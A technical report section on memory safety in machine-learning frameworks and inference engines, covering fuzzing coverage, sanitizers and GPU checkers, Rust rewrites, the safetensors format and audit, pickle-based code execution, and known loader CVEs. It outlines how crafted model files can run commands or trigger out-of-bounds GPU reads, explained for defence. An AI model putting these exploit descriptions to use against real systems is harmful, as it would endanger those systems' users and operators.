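A project's folder in the repository of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, proves only that somebody wrote at least one harness. The build script in the folder shows which harnesses exist and whether they test kernels, file loaders or just a text parser. A project such as PyTorch could run its own fuzzers without Google's service, so a missing folder doesn't prove that it does no fuzzing.

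OSS-Fuzz's published coverage percentages should be read with the same care as those in research papers. They count only code that the build includes in a harness. A project with a single harness for a small parser can therefore show 90% coverage even though its kernels don't appear in the report. Before comparing such a figure with the 25% or 30% in the research papers, a reviewer should check the report's line count against a `cloc` count of the repository.

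## Running sanitizers on tests and fuzzing runs

The faulty `abs_all` has `i <= n` in place of `i < n`, so it reads one number too many. A fuzzer that detects only crashes could run it for days without reporting anything. A sanitizer stops the program as soon as such an error occurs. It adds its checks to the code and runs on existing tests and fuzzing inputs, so developers don't have to write anything new.

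### How AddressSanitizer catches one extra read

AddressSanitizer, or ASan, is the standard sanitizer for memory errors in C and C++. It replaces the functions that allocate and free memory, and the compiler adds a check before each read and write (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, *AddressSanitizer*, 2012).

The replacement allocator surrounds every block with red zones, strips of memory that the program must never read or write. They were 128 bytes long by default in 2012. The compiler adds shorter ones around global variables and around arrays inside functions.

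ASan records which bytes are off limits in a separate area called shadow memory, with one shadow byte for every eight bytes of ordinary memory. Blocks start at multiples of eight, so within any group of eight bytes the usable ones come first, and one number k can describe the whole group:

| Shadow byte k | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | the program may use all eight bytes |
| 1 to 7 | the program may use only the first k bytes |
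| negative | the program may use none of them |

The shadow byte for address a is at

⌊a / 8⌋ + offset,

where the offset is a constant that keeps the shadow clear of the program's own data. Before the program reads or writes s bytes at address a, where s is 1, 2 or 4, the added check loads k and reports an error if

k ≠ 0 and (a mod 8) + s > k.

For eight bytes at a time, any k other than 0 is an error.

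Suppose a test gives the faulty `abs_all` three 32-bit numbers, and the block `in` starts at address 4096. It takes up 12 bytes. Leaving out the offset, shadow byte 512 is 0, byte 513 is 4 because only half of its group belongs to the block, and byte 514 is negative. The loop makes four reads:

| Read | Address | Shadow byte | k | (a mod 8) + 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `in[0]` | 4096 | 512 | 0 | not needed | allowed |
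| `in[1]` | 4100 | 512 | 0 | not needed | allowed |
| `in[2]` | 4104 | 513 | 4 | 4 | allowed |
| `in[3]` | 4108 | 513 | 4 | 8 | error |

ASan stops the program before the fourth read and prints where the program attempted the read and where it allocated the block. If the block held four numbers, the extra read would be at address 4112, whose shadow byte is negative, so the check would fail there too.

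ASan also delays the reuse of freed memory. When the program frees a block, ASan marks it as off limits and puts it in a queue, called the quarantine, which holds 256 MB by default. While the block is in the queue, ASan reports any access through an old pointer as an error. In ten months of testing the Chromium browser, ASan found more than 300 bugs, 210 of which were uses of freed memory.

### What it costs and what it misses

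Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73% with AddressSanitizer on a standard set of CPU benchmarks, and memory use rose to 3.37 times the normal level. Checking only writes cut the slowdown to 26%. Valgrind, an older tool that adds its checks to the compiled program as it runs, made the same benchmarks about 20 times slower. The current documentation from LLVM, the compiler project that maintains AddressSanitizer, gives a typical slowdown of 2 times. Slides by Serebryany (2011) report slowdowns of 1.5 to 4 times for server programs.

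That overhead is acceptable for a test suite but rules out most production use. LLVM also warns against running sanitizers in production because the runtime library was not designed to resist attackers.

ASan doesn't detect an access that jumps over the red zone into another live block. Tensor code can easily jump that far. In a matrix with 1,000 columns of 32-bit numbers, an error of one row shifts the access by 4,000 bytes. Large tensors also weaken the quarantine, since a single 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of 32-bit numbers fills all 256 MB of it. After a program frees such a matrix, ASan may reuse memory that was freed earlier, and it then misses accesses to that memory through stale pointers.

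ASan is also slow to check long ranges of memory, because it has to scan the shadow memory for the whole range. RangeSanitizer (Gorter, 2025) keeps the red zones but stores enough about each object to check a range in one step. It seems well suited to kernels that fill or copy large tensors.

### Threads, arithmetic and uninitialised memory

ThreadSanitizer (TSan) reports data races on CPUs, such as two threads of an inference engine claiming the same free cache slot without a lock. MemorySanitizer (MSan) reports when a program's behaviour depends on uninitialized memory, a common cause of results that change from run to run. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) reports operations that C and C++ leave undefined.

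Signed integer overflow is one of these undefined operations. If a CPU function calculates the number of elements in a 50,000 × 50,000 tensor with 32-bit integers, the answer of 2.5 billion doesn't fit, and the result usually wraps around to −1,794,967,296. A later size check such as `count < limit` would then pass. UBSan reports the overflow at the multiplication. However, it doesn't run inside CUDA kernels, where long inputs tend to cause such overflows in an inference engine.

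IREE, a machine-learning compiler project, lists the typical costs in its developer guide:

| Sanitizer | Slowdown | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| ASan | 2 times | 3 times |
| MSan | 3 times | not given |
| TSan | 5 to 15 times | 5 to 10 times |

ASan, MSan and TSan can't share a build, so using all three means compiling and testing the code three times. MSan also needs an instrumented version of every library the code uses. If an uninstrumented copy of Intel's MKL fills a tensor, MSan doesn't track the writes and treats the results as uninitialised. This makes MSan the hardest of the three to use on a framework.

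### Why rapid change doesn't break them

The compiler option `-fsanitize=address` turns on ASan, which enforces the rule that a program must stay inside live blocks of memory. The rule is the same for a convolution as for a request parser, so nobody has to write a specification. Even after a change as large as vLLM's new scheduler, the code needs only a rebuild to run under a sanitizer.

A sanitizer checks only the code that runs, so someone still has to write tests that run new code. If a test suite or fuzzer reaches 25% of a library's lines, a clean ASan run is evidence about only those lines.

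Even a line that runs under the sanitizer can hide an error, because an access may be out of bounds only for some inputs. *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (Ghosh, Nayak et al., 2026) gives an example from a fluid simulation. Its GPU kernel always starts 256 threads per group, and each thread reads one element of an array, at a position of up to 255. The array's length depends on two user-supplied numbers. If both are 1, the array has 24 elements and most of the threads read past its end. In a large simulation, every read is in bounds, so a sanitizer correctly reports nothing.

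SCuBA looks for out-of-bounds array accesses in GPU code at compile time. It uses the CPU code to determine how large each array is and the GPU code to determine which positions the threads can reach, then uses a solver to check whether any input could put a position outside its array. On 20 programs, it found 45 errors that Nvidia's runtime checker had missed, with no false alarms. Those programs are fairly small, and the CPU code that sets the array sizes is close to the kernel. In PyTorch, a tensor's size passes through the dispatcher and several other layers before a kernel uses it, so the same analysis would probably be much harder.

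### Allocators, Python and closed libraries

ASan and similar tools track only the blocks that a program requests from the system. Machine-learning software often requests one large block and divides it up itself. PyTorch does this on GPUs for speed, typically requesting 2 MB at a time for small tensors and giving each tensor a piece. If two 512-byte tensors are next to each other in that block, a write just past the end of the first changes the second, and a checker that tracks only the 2 MB block treats the write as legal.

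PyTorch users can turn this behaviour off while debugging by setting `PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING=1`, but this makes programs much slower. The allocator's developers can also use LLVM functions to tell the sanitizer which parts of a block are in use. Neither remedy helps when a kernel itself divides a block. Ghosh and colleagues show a signal-processing kernel that splits one block of fast GPU memory into three parts. With four sections and a width of 2, the second part starts at position 4 and the third at position 8, so the second part has room for four numbers. If one thread handles each section, the threads try to write eight numbers to the second part, and four of them land in the third.

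Python adds a practical difficulty. The standard Python program doesn't contain ASan, so an instrumented copy of PyTorch brings the ASan runtime in too late, after Python has already started, and the runtime stops with an error. Developers get around this by loading the runtime first:

```
LD_PRELOAD=$(clang -print-file-name=libclang_rt.asan-x86_64.so) \
ASAN_OPTIONS=detect_leaks=0:protect_shadow_gap=0 \
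PYTHONMALLOC=malloc python test_ops.py
```

The `detect_leaks` setting turns off leak reports, since Python leaves some memory unfreed when it exits. Setting `protect_shadow_gap=0` stops ASan from blocking a range of addresses that Nvidia's driver needs. The last setting makes Python request memory for each object separately, because its usual allocator also divides up larger blocks.

Closed libraries are a more lasting problem, because the compiler can't add checks to code that it doesn't compile. ASan intercepts calls to common functions such as `memcpy`, so it catches some errors in these libraries, but it doesn't report a stray write by one of MKL's own loops. Some open source code has the same problem. oneDNN generates many of its CPU kernels as machine code at run time, so the compiler can't add checks to them either.

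### Nvidia's GPU checker

ASan on the CPU can't check how a CUDA kernel uses GPU memory, but Nvidia supplies tools that can. According to Nvidia's *Compute Sanitizer*, memcheck looks for out-of-bounds or misaligned accesses, racecheck for data races, initcheck for reads of uninitialised memory and synccheck for misuse of barriers. These tools patch the GPU code as it runs, so unlike ASan on the CPU, they need no rebuild and can check closed libraries such as cuBLAS.

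By default, memcheck adds no red zones, and Nvidia's allocator may place two buffers back to back, so an overflow from one into the other can go unreported. The option `--padding 32` adds 32 forbidden bytes after each buffer. This uses more GPU memory, which is often scarce when a large model is running, and an access that lands beyond the padding can still go undetected.

Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, measured how much memcheck misses. They wrote 149 small CUDA programs, each with one deliberate error (144 memory errors and five races), and ran them on three kinds of Nvidia GPU.

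| Error | Tests | Found by memcheck |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow between buffers that the CPU code allocated on the GPU | 10 | 2 |
| Overflow between buffers that the kernel allocated itself | 10 | 6 |
| Overflow between buffers in CPU memory that the GPU can reach | 10 | 2 |
| Overflow between the fields of one object | 14 | 0 |
| Overflow in a thread's private memory | 26 | 2 |
| Overflow in memory that a group of threads shares | 22 | 2 |
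| Overflow in read-only memory | 4 | 0 |
| Pointer that strays from one kind of memory into another | 12 | 0 |
| Use or freeing of memory at the wrong time | 36 | 4 |
| Total | 144 | 18 |

Memcheck found 12.5% of the errors, with the same results on all three GPUs. The team chose the cases to cover every combination that might confuse a checker, including rare ones, so the result doesn't estimate how many real bugs Memcheck misses. Private memory accounts for 38 of the 144 tests, including 12 that the table counts under other kinds of error, but none of the 28 industrial GPU kernels surveyed in *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025) used it. Singh's team also appears to have left the padding option off.

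Still, memcheck misses some ordinary mistakes. When the CPU code had allocated the buffers, memcheck caught an overflow from one into another only if the overflow touched unallocated memory on the way. When a kernel had allocated the buffers itself, memcheck caught every contiguous overflow past the end of a buffer, even into a neighbouring buffer still in use. It caught the use of a buffer just after it was freed, but not once the program had given the same address to a new buffer, which is more dangerous. An inference engine that recycles cache memory between users could easily have that bug.

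Nvidia's other tools did better at narrower jobs. Initcheck found all four uninitialised reads. Racecheck found both races in memory shared by a group of threads, but none of the three in the GPU's main memory, which it doesn't check. Most tensors are in main memory, so a kernel can pass racecheck and still have races when it writes its output.

Newer versions of memcheck can also add checks when developers compile a kernel with the option `-fdevice-sanitize=memcheck`. These checks record where each pointer's buffer begins and ends, so memcheck can still report an error when an access lands in a neighbouring buffer. They need the source code, so developers cannot add them to closed-source libraries.

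Changes to a project's code require only a rebuild, but Nvidia also has to update its checker, memcheck, for new chips. Kernels for recent GPUs use special instructions that copy large pieces of memory in the background, and according to Nvidia's release notes, memcheck gained support for some forms of these only in version 2025.2.

### How slow GPU checking is

In *(Offload) ASAN via Software Managed Virtual Memory*, Doerfert, McDonough and Singhal (2024) timed Nvidia's and AMD's checkers on XSBench, a small program that imitates part of a nuclear simulation. The figures are approximate.

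| GPU and programming system | Normal run | With the manufacturer's checker |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100, CUDA | 0.4 seconds | 33 to 55 seconds |
| Nvidia V100, OpenMP | under 2 seconds | 50 to 110 seconds |
| AMD MI-250X, HIP | 0.22 seconds | 2.45 seconds |
| AMD MI-250X, OpenMP | 1 second | 60 seconds |

XSBench does little except look up values in memory, so it is probably close to the worst case. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) reports much smaller slowdowns when fuzzing 14 CUDA programs. Memcheck cut inputs per second by 39%, initcheck by 32% and racecheck by 66%. The slowdowns were probably smaller because starting CUDA takes up much of each short run, with or without a checker.

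Nvidia's tools all depend on the same interface to the GPU, so only one can run at a time, and none can run together with the tool that measures coverage inside kernels. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis's fuzzer, cuFuzz, therefore runs an input in separate processes, one to measure coverage and others for the sanitizers. They suggest running the sanitizers only on some inputs, such as those that reach new code. cuFuzz found 43 bugs, 19 of them in commercial libraries.

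A sanitizer can accurately report an error that could not occur when the whole program runs. On nine open-source programs, fuzzing each kernel separately produced 16 false alarms, because it fed the kernels arguments that the CPU code would have rejected. Fuzzing the whole programs produced no false alarms.

AMD instead extended ASan itself to its GPUs. *Using the AddressSanitizer on a GPU (beta release)* (2024) explains that developers must rebuild their kernels, but AMD supplies instrumented copies of its own libraries. In its demonstration, 110 threads each write one 4-byte integer to a buffer with room for 100. ASan reports the group containing the last ten threads and lists the ten bad addresses. AMD warns of a slowdown of three times or more. The beta did not check private memory or memory shared by a group of threads.

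To use AMD's checker, the developer has to compile for a GPU mode called XNACK. If the option is missing, the compiler prints a warning but still builds the program, without any checks on the GPU. A clean run of that program is not evidence that its GPU code is free of errors.

Recent research tools are much faster. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sanitizer for ordinary Nvidia GPUs that stores each buffer's bounds next to the buffer and tags pointers. Across 44 programs, including two Llama language models, it slowed execution by 13% on average and used 0.3% more memory. With that overhead, a project could run it on every GPU test. However, the team tested its accuracy on only 33 programs with known errors, a set that Singh and colleagues consider too small and narrow. Singh and colleagues evaluated only Nvidia's tools on their own benchmark of 149 programs, so CuSafe's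 accuracy on it is unknown.

The GPUArmor design would add even less overhead, an average of 2.3%, but it needs hardware that no GPU on sale has. For now, the slow checkers suit nightly tests of selected kernels better than tests of every change.

### Which projects run them, and how often

PyTorch has run ASan in its test system for years. An older version of a PyTorch workflow file schedules a group of slow tests, including an ASan build, every four hours. At the current pace of 56 commits a day, about nine commits land between starts, so developers have few commits to check when a test fails. A record of one test run, PyTorch's *[optim] Fix*, also shows ASan tests alongside the ordinary ones.

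Developers have to keep adjusting the ASan job so that it runs quickly and reliably. Around 2022 the ASan tests ran on three machines for about two hours each, and PyTorch's *shard asan 3->4* added a fourth. When developers added ASan tests for functorch, a part of PyTorch that transforms functions, the run took more than four hours. samdow's *[functorch] Add shard to run functorch tests with asan* cut this to 30 minutes by leaving out the operator tests as probably redundant. PyTorch's *Disable test_variable_sharing on ASAN due to non-deterministically hang* disabled a test that sometimes hung under ASan. Skipping these tests is reasonable, but it means the ASan job covers less than the ordinary test suite.

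The compiler version matters too. PyTorch's *[BE] Move ASAN from clang-12 to clang-15* updated the compiler so that the public tests might catch a reported heap overflow.

IREE runs ASan on proposed and merged changes, but it runs TSan only on weekday mornings because TSan is much slower (IREE, *CI*, 2024). In 2025, JAX, Google's framework built on XLA, had nightly jobs for both sanitizers, and llama.cpp ran separate ASan, TSan and UBSan builds on changes to its code. vLLM is mostly Python, so a sanitizer build of its own repository would check little. Most of the native code it runs comes from PyTorch, Nvidia and kernel libraries such as FlashInfer, and has to be tested where it is developed.

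Projects add and drop these jobs, so a reviewer should search the current test configuration. Run at the top of a copy of the repository, this command lists the files that mention a sanitizer:

```
grep -rilE 'asan|tsan|ubsan|sanitize' .github .ci .buildkite
```

The matching files show how often each job runs and whether a failure blocks a change or only produces a warning. In PyTorch, a second search shows which tests the ASan job skips:

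```
grep -rn 'TEST_WITH_ASAN' test/
```

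## Replacing components with memory-safe code

A sanitizer finds a memory error only if some test triggers it, whereas a memory-safe language prevents such errors for every input. Python is memory-safe but far too slow for the loops inside a kernel. Rust is also memory-safe and runs about as fast as C++, so people who rewrite native parts of machine-learning software usually choose Rust.

### What Rust checks

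Here is the faulty `abs_all` again, this time in Rust:

```rust
fn abs_all(input: &[f32], out: &mut [f32]) -> Result<(), &'static str> {
    if input.len() > out.len() { return Err("output too small"); }
    for i in 0..=input.len() {
        out[i] = input[i].abs();
    }
    Ok(())
}
```

The range `0..=input.len()` includes its last value, which is the same mistake as `i <= n`. The type `&[f32]` is a slice, an address together with a length, so the caller no longer passes sizes that could be wrong. Rust compares each index with the slice's length. If `input` holds three numbers, the fourth pass tries to read `input[3]`, the comparison fails and the program panics, or stops with an error message. The bug could still take a service down, but the program never reads past the end of the slice.

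Two more rules apply when the program compiles, so they cost nothing at run time. Under the ownership rule, every value has one owner, and Rust frees the memory once, when the owner goes away. Under the borrowing rule, other code can use the value through references. There can be any number of read-only references or a single one that allows writing, and no reference can outlast the value. This code therefore doesn't compile:

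```rust
let mut cache = vec![1.0, 2.0, 3.0];
let first = &cache[0];
cache.clear();
println!("{first}");
```

Clearing the cache requires write access, but `first` still refers to one of its elements. The equivalent C++ compiles and, when run, reads an element that no longer exists.

The borrowing rule also replaces part of the hand proof of `abs_all`, which needed a precondition that the two blocks don't overlap. The Rust compiler rejects any call in which `input` and `out` overlap, because `input` is read-only and `out` is writable. The same rule prevents data races between CPU threads.

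Memory-safe code can still contain logic errors. For example, an engine that identifies its cache slots by number might give slot 7 to a new request while an old one is still reading it. Every access stays in bounds, so the Rust compiler accepts the program, but one user receives another's data. vLLM's own code is mostly Python, which is also memory-safe, and the fuzzer GRIEF still found several cases in which one request corrupted another's stored results.

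### What "unsafe" gives back

Some operations, such as calling a C++ library or treating raw bytes as numbers, can't follow these rules. Rust allows them inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for what the compiler can't check. A mistake in one such block can corrupt memory anywhere in the program.

Candle, a machine-learning framework that Hugging Face wrote in Rust, has a typical unsafe block in the code that loads weights. The loader has to turn the bytes of a weight file into 32-bit numbers. Copying gigabytes would be slow, so the code in docs.rs' *candle-core 0.3.0* reinterprets the bytes where they are. According to a comment, this is safe because the code has just checked that the address is a multiple of the number's size. The block also needs the right count of numbers, which the code gets by dividing the number of bytes by four and ignoring any remainder.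 A reviewer has to confirm both the address check and the count, because the compiler would accept the block even if either were wrong.

Calling C++ from Rust weakens the memory-safety guarantee further. Rust can check the types of the arguments in a call to cuBLAS, but not whether the sizes match the buffers or what the library does after the call. Memory safety then depends on trusting the whole library, as would a proof about code that calls it.

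This command lists the unsafe code in a Rust repository:

```
grep -rnw unsafe --include='*.rs' .
```

The tool cargo-geiger also counts unsafe code in the project's dependencies. The list of unsafe blocks matters most in a codebase that changes quickly. The compiler repeats its checks at every build, so a commit that touches only safe code requires no repairs unless an unsafe block relies on that code. In Candle's loader, such code would include the line that computes the count.

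### A file format with nothing to execute

The best-known replacement is safetensors, a file format for weights and a small Rust library that reads it. It was created by Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of models. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes a file with three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header, written in the common text format JSON, lists each tensor's name, data type, shape and position. The rest of the file holds the tensors' values.

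The library's source code, in docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*, includes a tiny example file of 84 bytes:

| Bytes | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | the number 60, the length of the header |
| 9 to 68 | `{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` |
| 69 to 84 | four 32-bit integers, all zero |

The two offsets are the start and end of the tensor, counted from the end of the header. Before the library hands out any tensor, it checks that:

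1. the file has at least eight bytes, N is at most 100 million, and the header fits in the file;
2. the header is valid text and valid JSON;
3. the first tensor starts at 0 and each later one starts where the previous one ended;
4. each tensor's shape and data type give exactly the number of bytes between its offsets;
5. the last tensor ends exactly where the file ends.

If an attacker changes the offsets in the example to [0, 1600] to try to make a program read past the end of the file, the fourth check fails because a 2 × 2 tensor of 4-byte integers takes up only 16 bytes. If the attacker also changes the shape to [20, 20], the sizes agree at 1,600 bytes, but the fifth check fails because the file is too short.

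### What the audit found

Some of these checks exist because of an audit that Hugging Face commissioned with the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits spent two person-weeks on the audit and made ten findings, none of high severity. The auditors found no unsafe code in the library, though its Python interface used a little to map files into memory.

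Rust didn't prevent one of the bugs found, but it limited the harm. The library multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking for overflow, which Rust checks by default only in debugging builds. A header could declare a list of 4,611,686,018,427,387,908 (2⁶² + 4) numbers of 4 bytes each. The list would need 2⁶⁴ + 16 bytes, but a 64-bit integer can't hold that number, so the result wrapped around to 16, and a file with 16 bytes of data passed every check. A program that then tried to read the thousandth number would have panicked, because Rust still compared the position with the real length of the data. The same mistake in C++ could have let the program read whatever was in memory there. Hugging Face now uses multiplication that reports an overflow.

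The library also ignored extra data at the end of a file, a flaw unrelated to memory safety. An attacker could append a second model in another format, so that one program would load the harmless weights and another the malicious ones. Dahlgren and colleagues demonstrated the technique by publishing their report as a PDF that is also a ZIP file containing four such examples. A similar problem arose when a JSON header listed the same tensor name twice. Hugging Face's library rejected the file, Python's JSON reader kept the last entry, and one reader written in Go kept the first. Hugging Face fixed the first problem with the fifth check and addressed the second in the documentation, which now forbids duplicate names, with a warning that other readers may allow them.

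The tests covered 87% of the library's lines but exercised few of the paths that reject bad files. Hugging Face added tests and resolved nine of the ten findings. It left the tenth, about tensors with no elements, unresolved because PyTorch produces files that contain them.

Two person-weeks was enough largely because the library is small. According to Hugging Face's own comparison, it has about 400 lines of code, against 210,000 for the library behind HDF5, an older format that TensorFlow users often chose. It is also small enough to be a reasonable target for the AI-written proofs about Rust code.

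### A file format that is a program

PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's standard way of storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python runs to rebuild the stored objects. Most of them build data such as numbers and lists, but one imports a Python function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how an attacker can use these two instructions to import `os.system`, which runs operating-system commands, and call it so that loading the model runs a command of the attacker's choice.

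A malicious pickle file can run code without any memory error, because pickle is designed to let files call Python functions. A pickle reader written in safe Rust would be just as dangerous if it could still call any Python function. Safetensors is safer than pickle mainly because its files can't name a function, and the choice of language matters less.

Pickle is still common. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face's site, and the company is working with PyTorch's developers on using it inside PyTorch, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). But in March 2025, about 45% of the site's popular repositories (those with at least 1,000 downloads a month) contained a pickle file. Repositories with only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month. Those with both pickle and Safetensors files had 1.7 billion, although download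 counts don't show which file people loaded.

Two older defences have large gaps. Scanners look for calls to known dangerous functions, but Kellas and colleagues got two backdoored models past two leading scanners. PyTorch's restricted loader, which users switch on with `weights_only=True`, allows only a short list of functions. In their sample of 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files, 15.4% held at least one model that the loader would reject under its default list. Some libraries therefore switch the restriction off for their users, including flair, a text-analysis library with a model that has more than a million downloads.

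The tool PickleBall reads a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, and blocks everything else. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. An attacker could still try to do damage with the functions it allows.

### The hole in the restricted loader

For years PyTorch's documentation described `weights_only=True` as safe. In April 2025 PyTorch disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in version 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious model run code even with that setting on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

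Zhou and Song, who found the flaw, explain it in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025). The restricted loader also accepted files in TorchScript, an older PyTorch format that stores a model as a program. The limits on pickle's functions didn't apply to that program, and they found a way to make it run commands. A comment in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025) instead attributes the flaw to an old tar-based format that PyTorch could only load unsafely. In both accounts, an attacker could avoid a restriction on one kind of file by using another kind. Zhou and Song's account is better evidence of how the attack worked because they found it.

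The CVE record classifies CVE-2025-32434 as "deserialization of untrusted data", not a memory error. Neither a sanitizer nor a rewrite in Rust would have removed it if the new loader had accepted the same files. The flaw also undid a fix in vLLM, which had closed its own vulnerability by setting `weights_only=True`. According to GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025), vLLM therefore remained vulnerable wherever it ran on PyTorch older than 2.6.0.

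OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) describes a later flaw in the same loader that let a crafted file corrupt memory, for instance by applying an instruction meant for dictionaries to another type of object. Bounds and type checks like those Rust enforces would probably have made the loader stop with an error instead. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* now warns that memory corruption "might still be possible" during a restricted load. It also warns that a file can load correctly and cause an out-of-bounds access later, when other code uses numbers from the file as positions.

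### What people have rewritten, and what they haven't

Most rewrites are at the edges of the stack. Hugging Face's tokenizers library and OpenAI's tiktoken, which both split text into tokens, have Rust cores. SGLang's router, which spreads requests over several copies of the engine, is written in Rust, as is much of Nvidia's Dynamo, which coordinates engines across many machines. Hugging Face's serving program, Text Generation Inference, has a Rust front end that passes requests to model code in Python. These parts are good candidates for rewriting because they read data from outsiders and do little arithmetic.

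Candle and another project, Burn, go further and replace the framework, but Candle's kernels for Nvidia GPUs are still written in CUDA. Burn's developers write GPU kernels in CubeCL, a language based on Rust that compiles to code for several kinds of chip. In CubeCL, every GPU thread receives the same writable output, so Rust's borrowing rule doesn't guarantee that threads write to different places. Checking that still requires a tool such as GPUVerify or LARK.

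PyTorch's core, TensorFlow's kernels and llama.cpp remain large C++ codebases. Many products that run models on people's own machines share llama.cpp's core, which manages memory by hand. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, an audit by the security company Cyera, found ten vulnerabilities there in 2026. *LIMA* (Sen, Longoria and Liu, 2026) collected 60 public vulnerabilities that untrusted model files can trigger in llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI.

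A memory-safe outer layer can do little to protect the unsafe code beneath it. Ollama, for example, handles downloads and settings in Go, a memory-safe language, but runs models in a C++ engine. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo, 2025) describes a heap overflow found by fuzzing Ollama with malformed model files. The Go code accepted oversized text fields, and the C++ code copied them into a fixed-size structure without checking their length. Rewriting one layer in a memory-safe language protects the next layer only if the new code also performs any checks that the next layer omits.

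### Valid fields that don't fit together

Numbers from a model file can cause the same problem on a GPU. Keys's 2026 CanSecWest talk, *AI Security at Scale*, described model files that parse without an error but still make a GPU kernel read outside its buffers. Each field is valid on its own, but nothing checks that the fields are consistent with each other.

The public example in the talk is GPTQModel, a library for quantized models, which store their weights as small integers to save memory. It is probably the flaw in OSV's *CVE-2026-86288* (2026), which concerns the same kernel. To recover a weight, the kernel multiplies the integer by a scale. Columns of the matrix share scales in groups, and a tensor called `g_idx` gives the group of each column. Leaving out a correction for the zero point, the calculation is

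weight[i][j] = scale[i][g_idx[j]] × integer[i][j].

In a layer with 256 columns in two groups of 128, `g_idx` has 256 entries, each 0 or 1, and each row has two scales. Suppose an attacker sets one entry to 1,000,000, a valid 32-bit integer. All shapes and offsets are still correct, so a safetensors file containing this tensor passes all five checks. The kernel then tries to read scale number 1,000,000 from a row that has two. If each scale takes four bytes, it reads about 4 MB beyond the row, where there may be another tensor or unmapped memory.

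The missing rule is 0 ≤ g_idx[j] < number of groups, for every j. Safetensors can't enforce it because the format treats a tensor's contents as plain numbers and doesn't record that one tensor holds positions in another. Using Rust on the CPU wouldn't have prevented the bad access by itself, since it happens in a Triton kernel. Checking the rule when the layer loads takes only 256 comparisons, but someone has to know that the rule exists. GPTQModel's developers fixed the flaw in version 7.3.0.

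Hugging Face plans formal support in safetensors for GPTQ, the kind of quantization involved here. That would be an obvious place to add the rule, if the developers decide to check the values as well as the layout. Each new quantization method would need its own rules.

A safe format for a model's weights does not protect against flaws in other parts of the loading process. In July 2026 the security firm Zafran published three flaws in Hugging Face's diffusers library that let a crafted model repository run code despite a setting meant to prevent it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*.

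### Translating C++ with AI agents

Until recently, rewriting the millions of lines in the C++ cores took too much work to be practical. AI agents have greatly reduced the work of translating code. In February 2026 Andreas Kling, who founded the Ladybird web browser, described using two coding agents to port part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The port produced about 25,000 lines in about two weeks, and Kling estimated that it would have taken several months by hand. Kling decided what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The Rust version had to produce exactly the same output as the C++ version, and the port broke none of the project's tests.

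At that pace, one person would need about 80 weeks to port a million lines, assuming the work grows in proportion to length. PyTorch would merge roughly 31,000 commits in that time. Twenty people working on separate parts could finish in four weeks, and agents could also port the 1,600 or so commits merged in the meantime. These figures are optimistic for a framework, because Ladybird's parser does a well-defined job and has an extensive public test suite, while PyTorch's C++ is tied to Python, to code that its build tools generate and to closed libraries.

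Tests are also weaker evidence for tensor code. Comparing outputs exactly works for a kernel only if the Rust version adds the numbers in the same order, and fuzzers typically leave most of a framework's code untested. Untested code translated into safe Rust could compute the wrong thing, but it could not corrupt memory. That advantage disappears if the translation keeps the original's pointers. C2Rust, an older automatic translator, keeps them, and most of its output is unsafe code.

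### Adding the checks to C++

C++ projects can get some of Rust's protection without a rewrite. Normally, nothing checks that i is within bounds when a program reads element i of a `std::vector`, the standard library's resizable array. The main standard libraries have a hardened mode that adds this check and stops the program if i is too large. Developers turn it on with a compiler setting and rebuild. The next version of the language, C++26, makes such checks part of the standard.

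In November 2024 Google reported that turning these checks on across its server software had slowed it by an average of 0.30%. The checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs, and crashes from invalid memory accesses fell by about 30%. By comparison, AddressSanitizer slowed its benchmarks by 73%. The slowdown from these checks is small partly because the compiler removes those it can prove unnecessary. In the correct `abs_all`, the size test at the top guarantees that i stays below both lengths, so the compiler can often drop the check inside the loop. In the faulty version it has to keep the check, which then stops the program at the extra read. A tight loop whose indices come from another tensor, such as `g_idx`, would have to run the check on every element.

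The hardened mode doesn't detect every use of freed memory, and it affects only code that uses the library's own types. The C version of `abs_all` takes plain pointers, so hardened mode would have no effect on it until its developer replaced each pointer and length with a `std::span`, C++'s equivalent of a Rust slice. Kernels in PyTorch and TensorFlow mostly reach their data through plain pointers or the frameworks' own tensor classes, so these projects would have to make the same change kernel by kernel, or build checks into those classes. Hardened mode also has no effect on code that a project doesn't compile itself, such as MKL or cuBLAS.

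## Isolating or freezing the code that cannot be checked

Proofs, fuzzing, sanitizers and rewrites each leave much of a framework or engine unchecked. Developers can also accept that the unchecked code has flaws and design the system so that those flaws can't break the property they care about most. For an AI company, that property is often the secrecy of its model weights and customers' prompts. Developers can protect these secrets by keeping them out of reach of the code that changes, or by freezing the code so that people have time to check it.

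### A small loader in front of the chip

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a design that isolates the engine. The post describes the work as early research and accompanied a joint paper with the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular).

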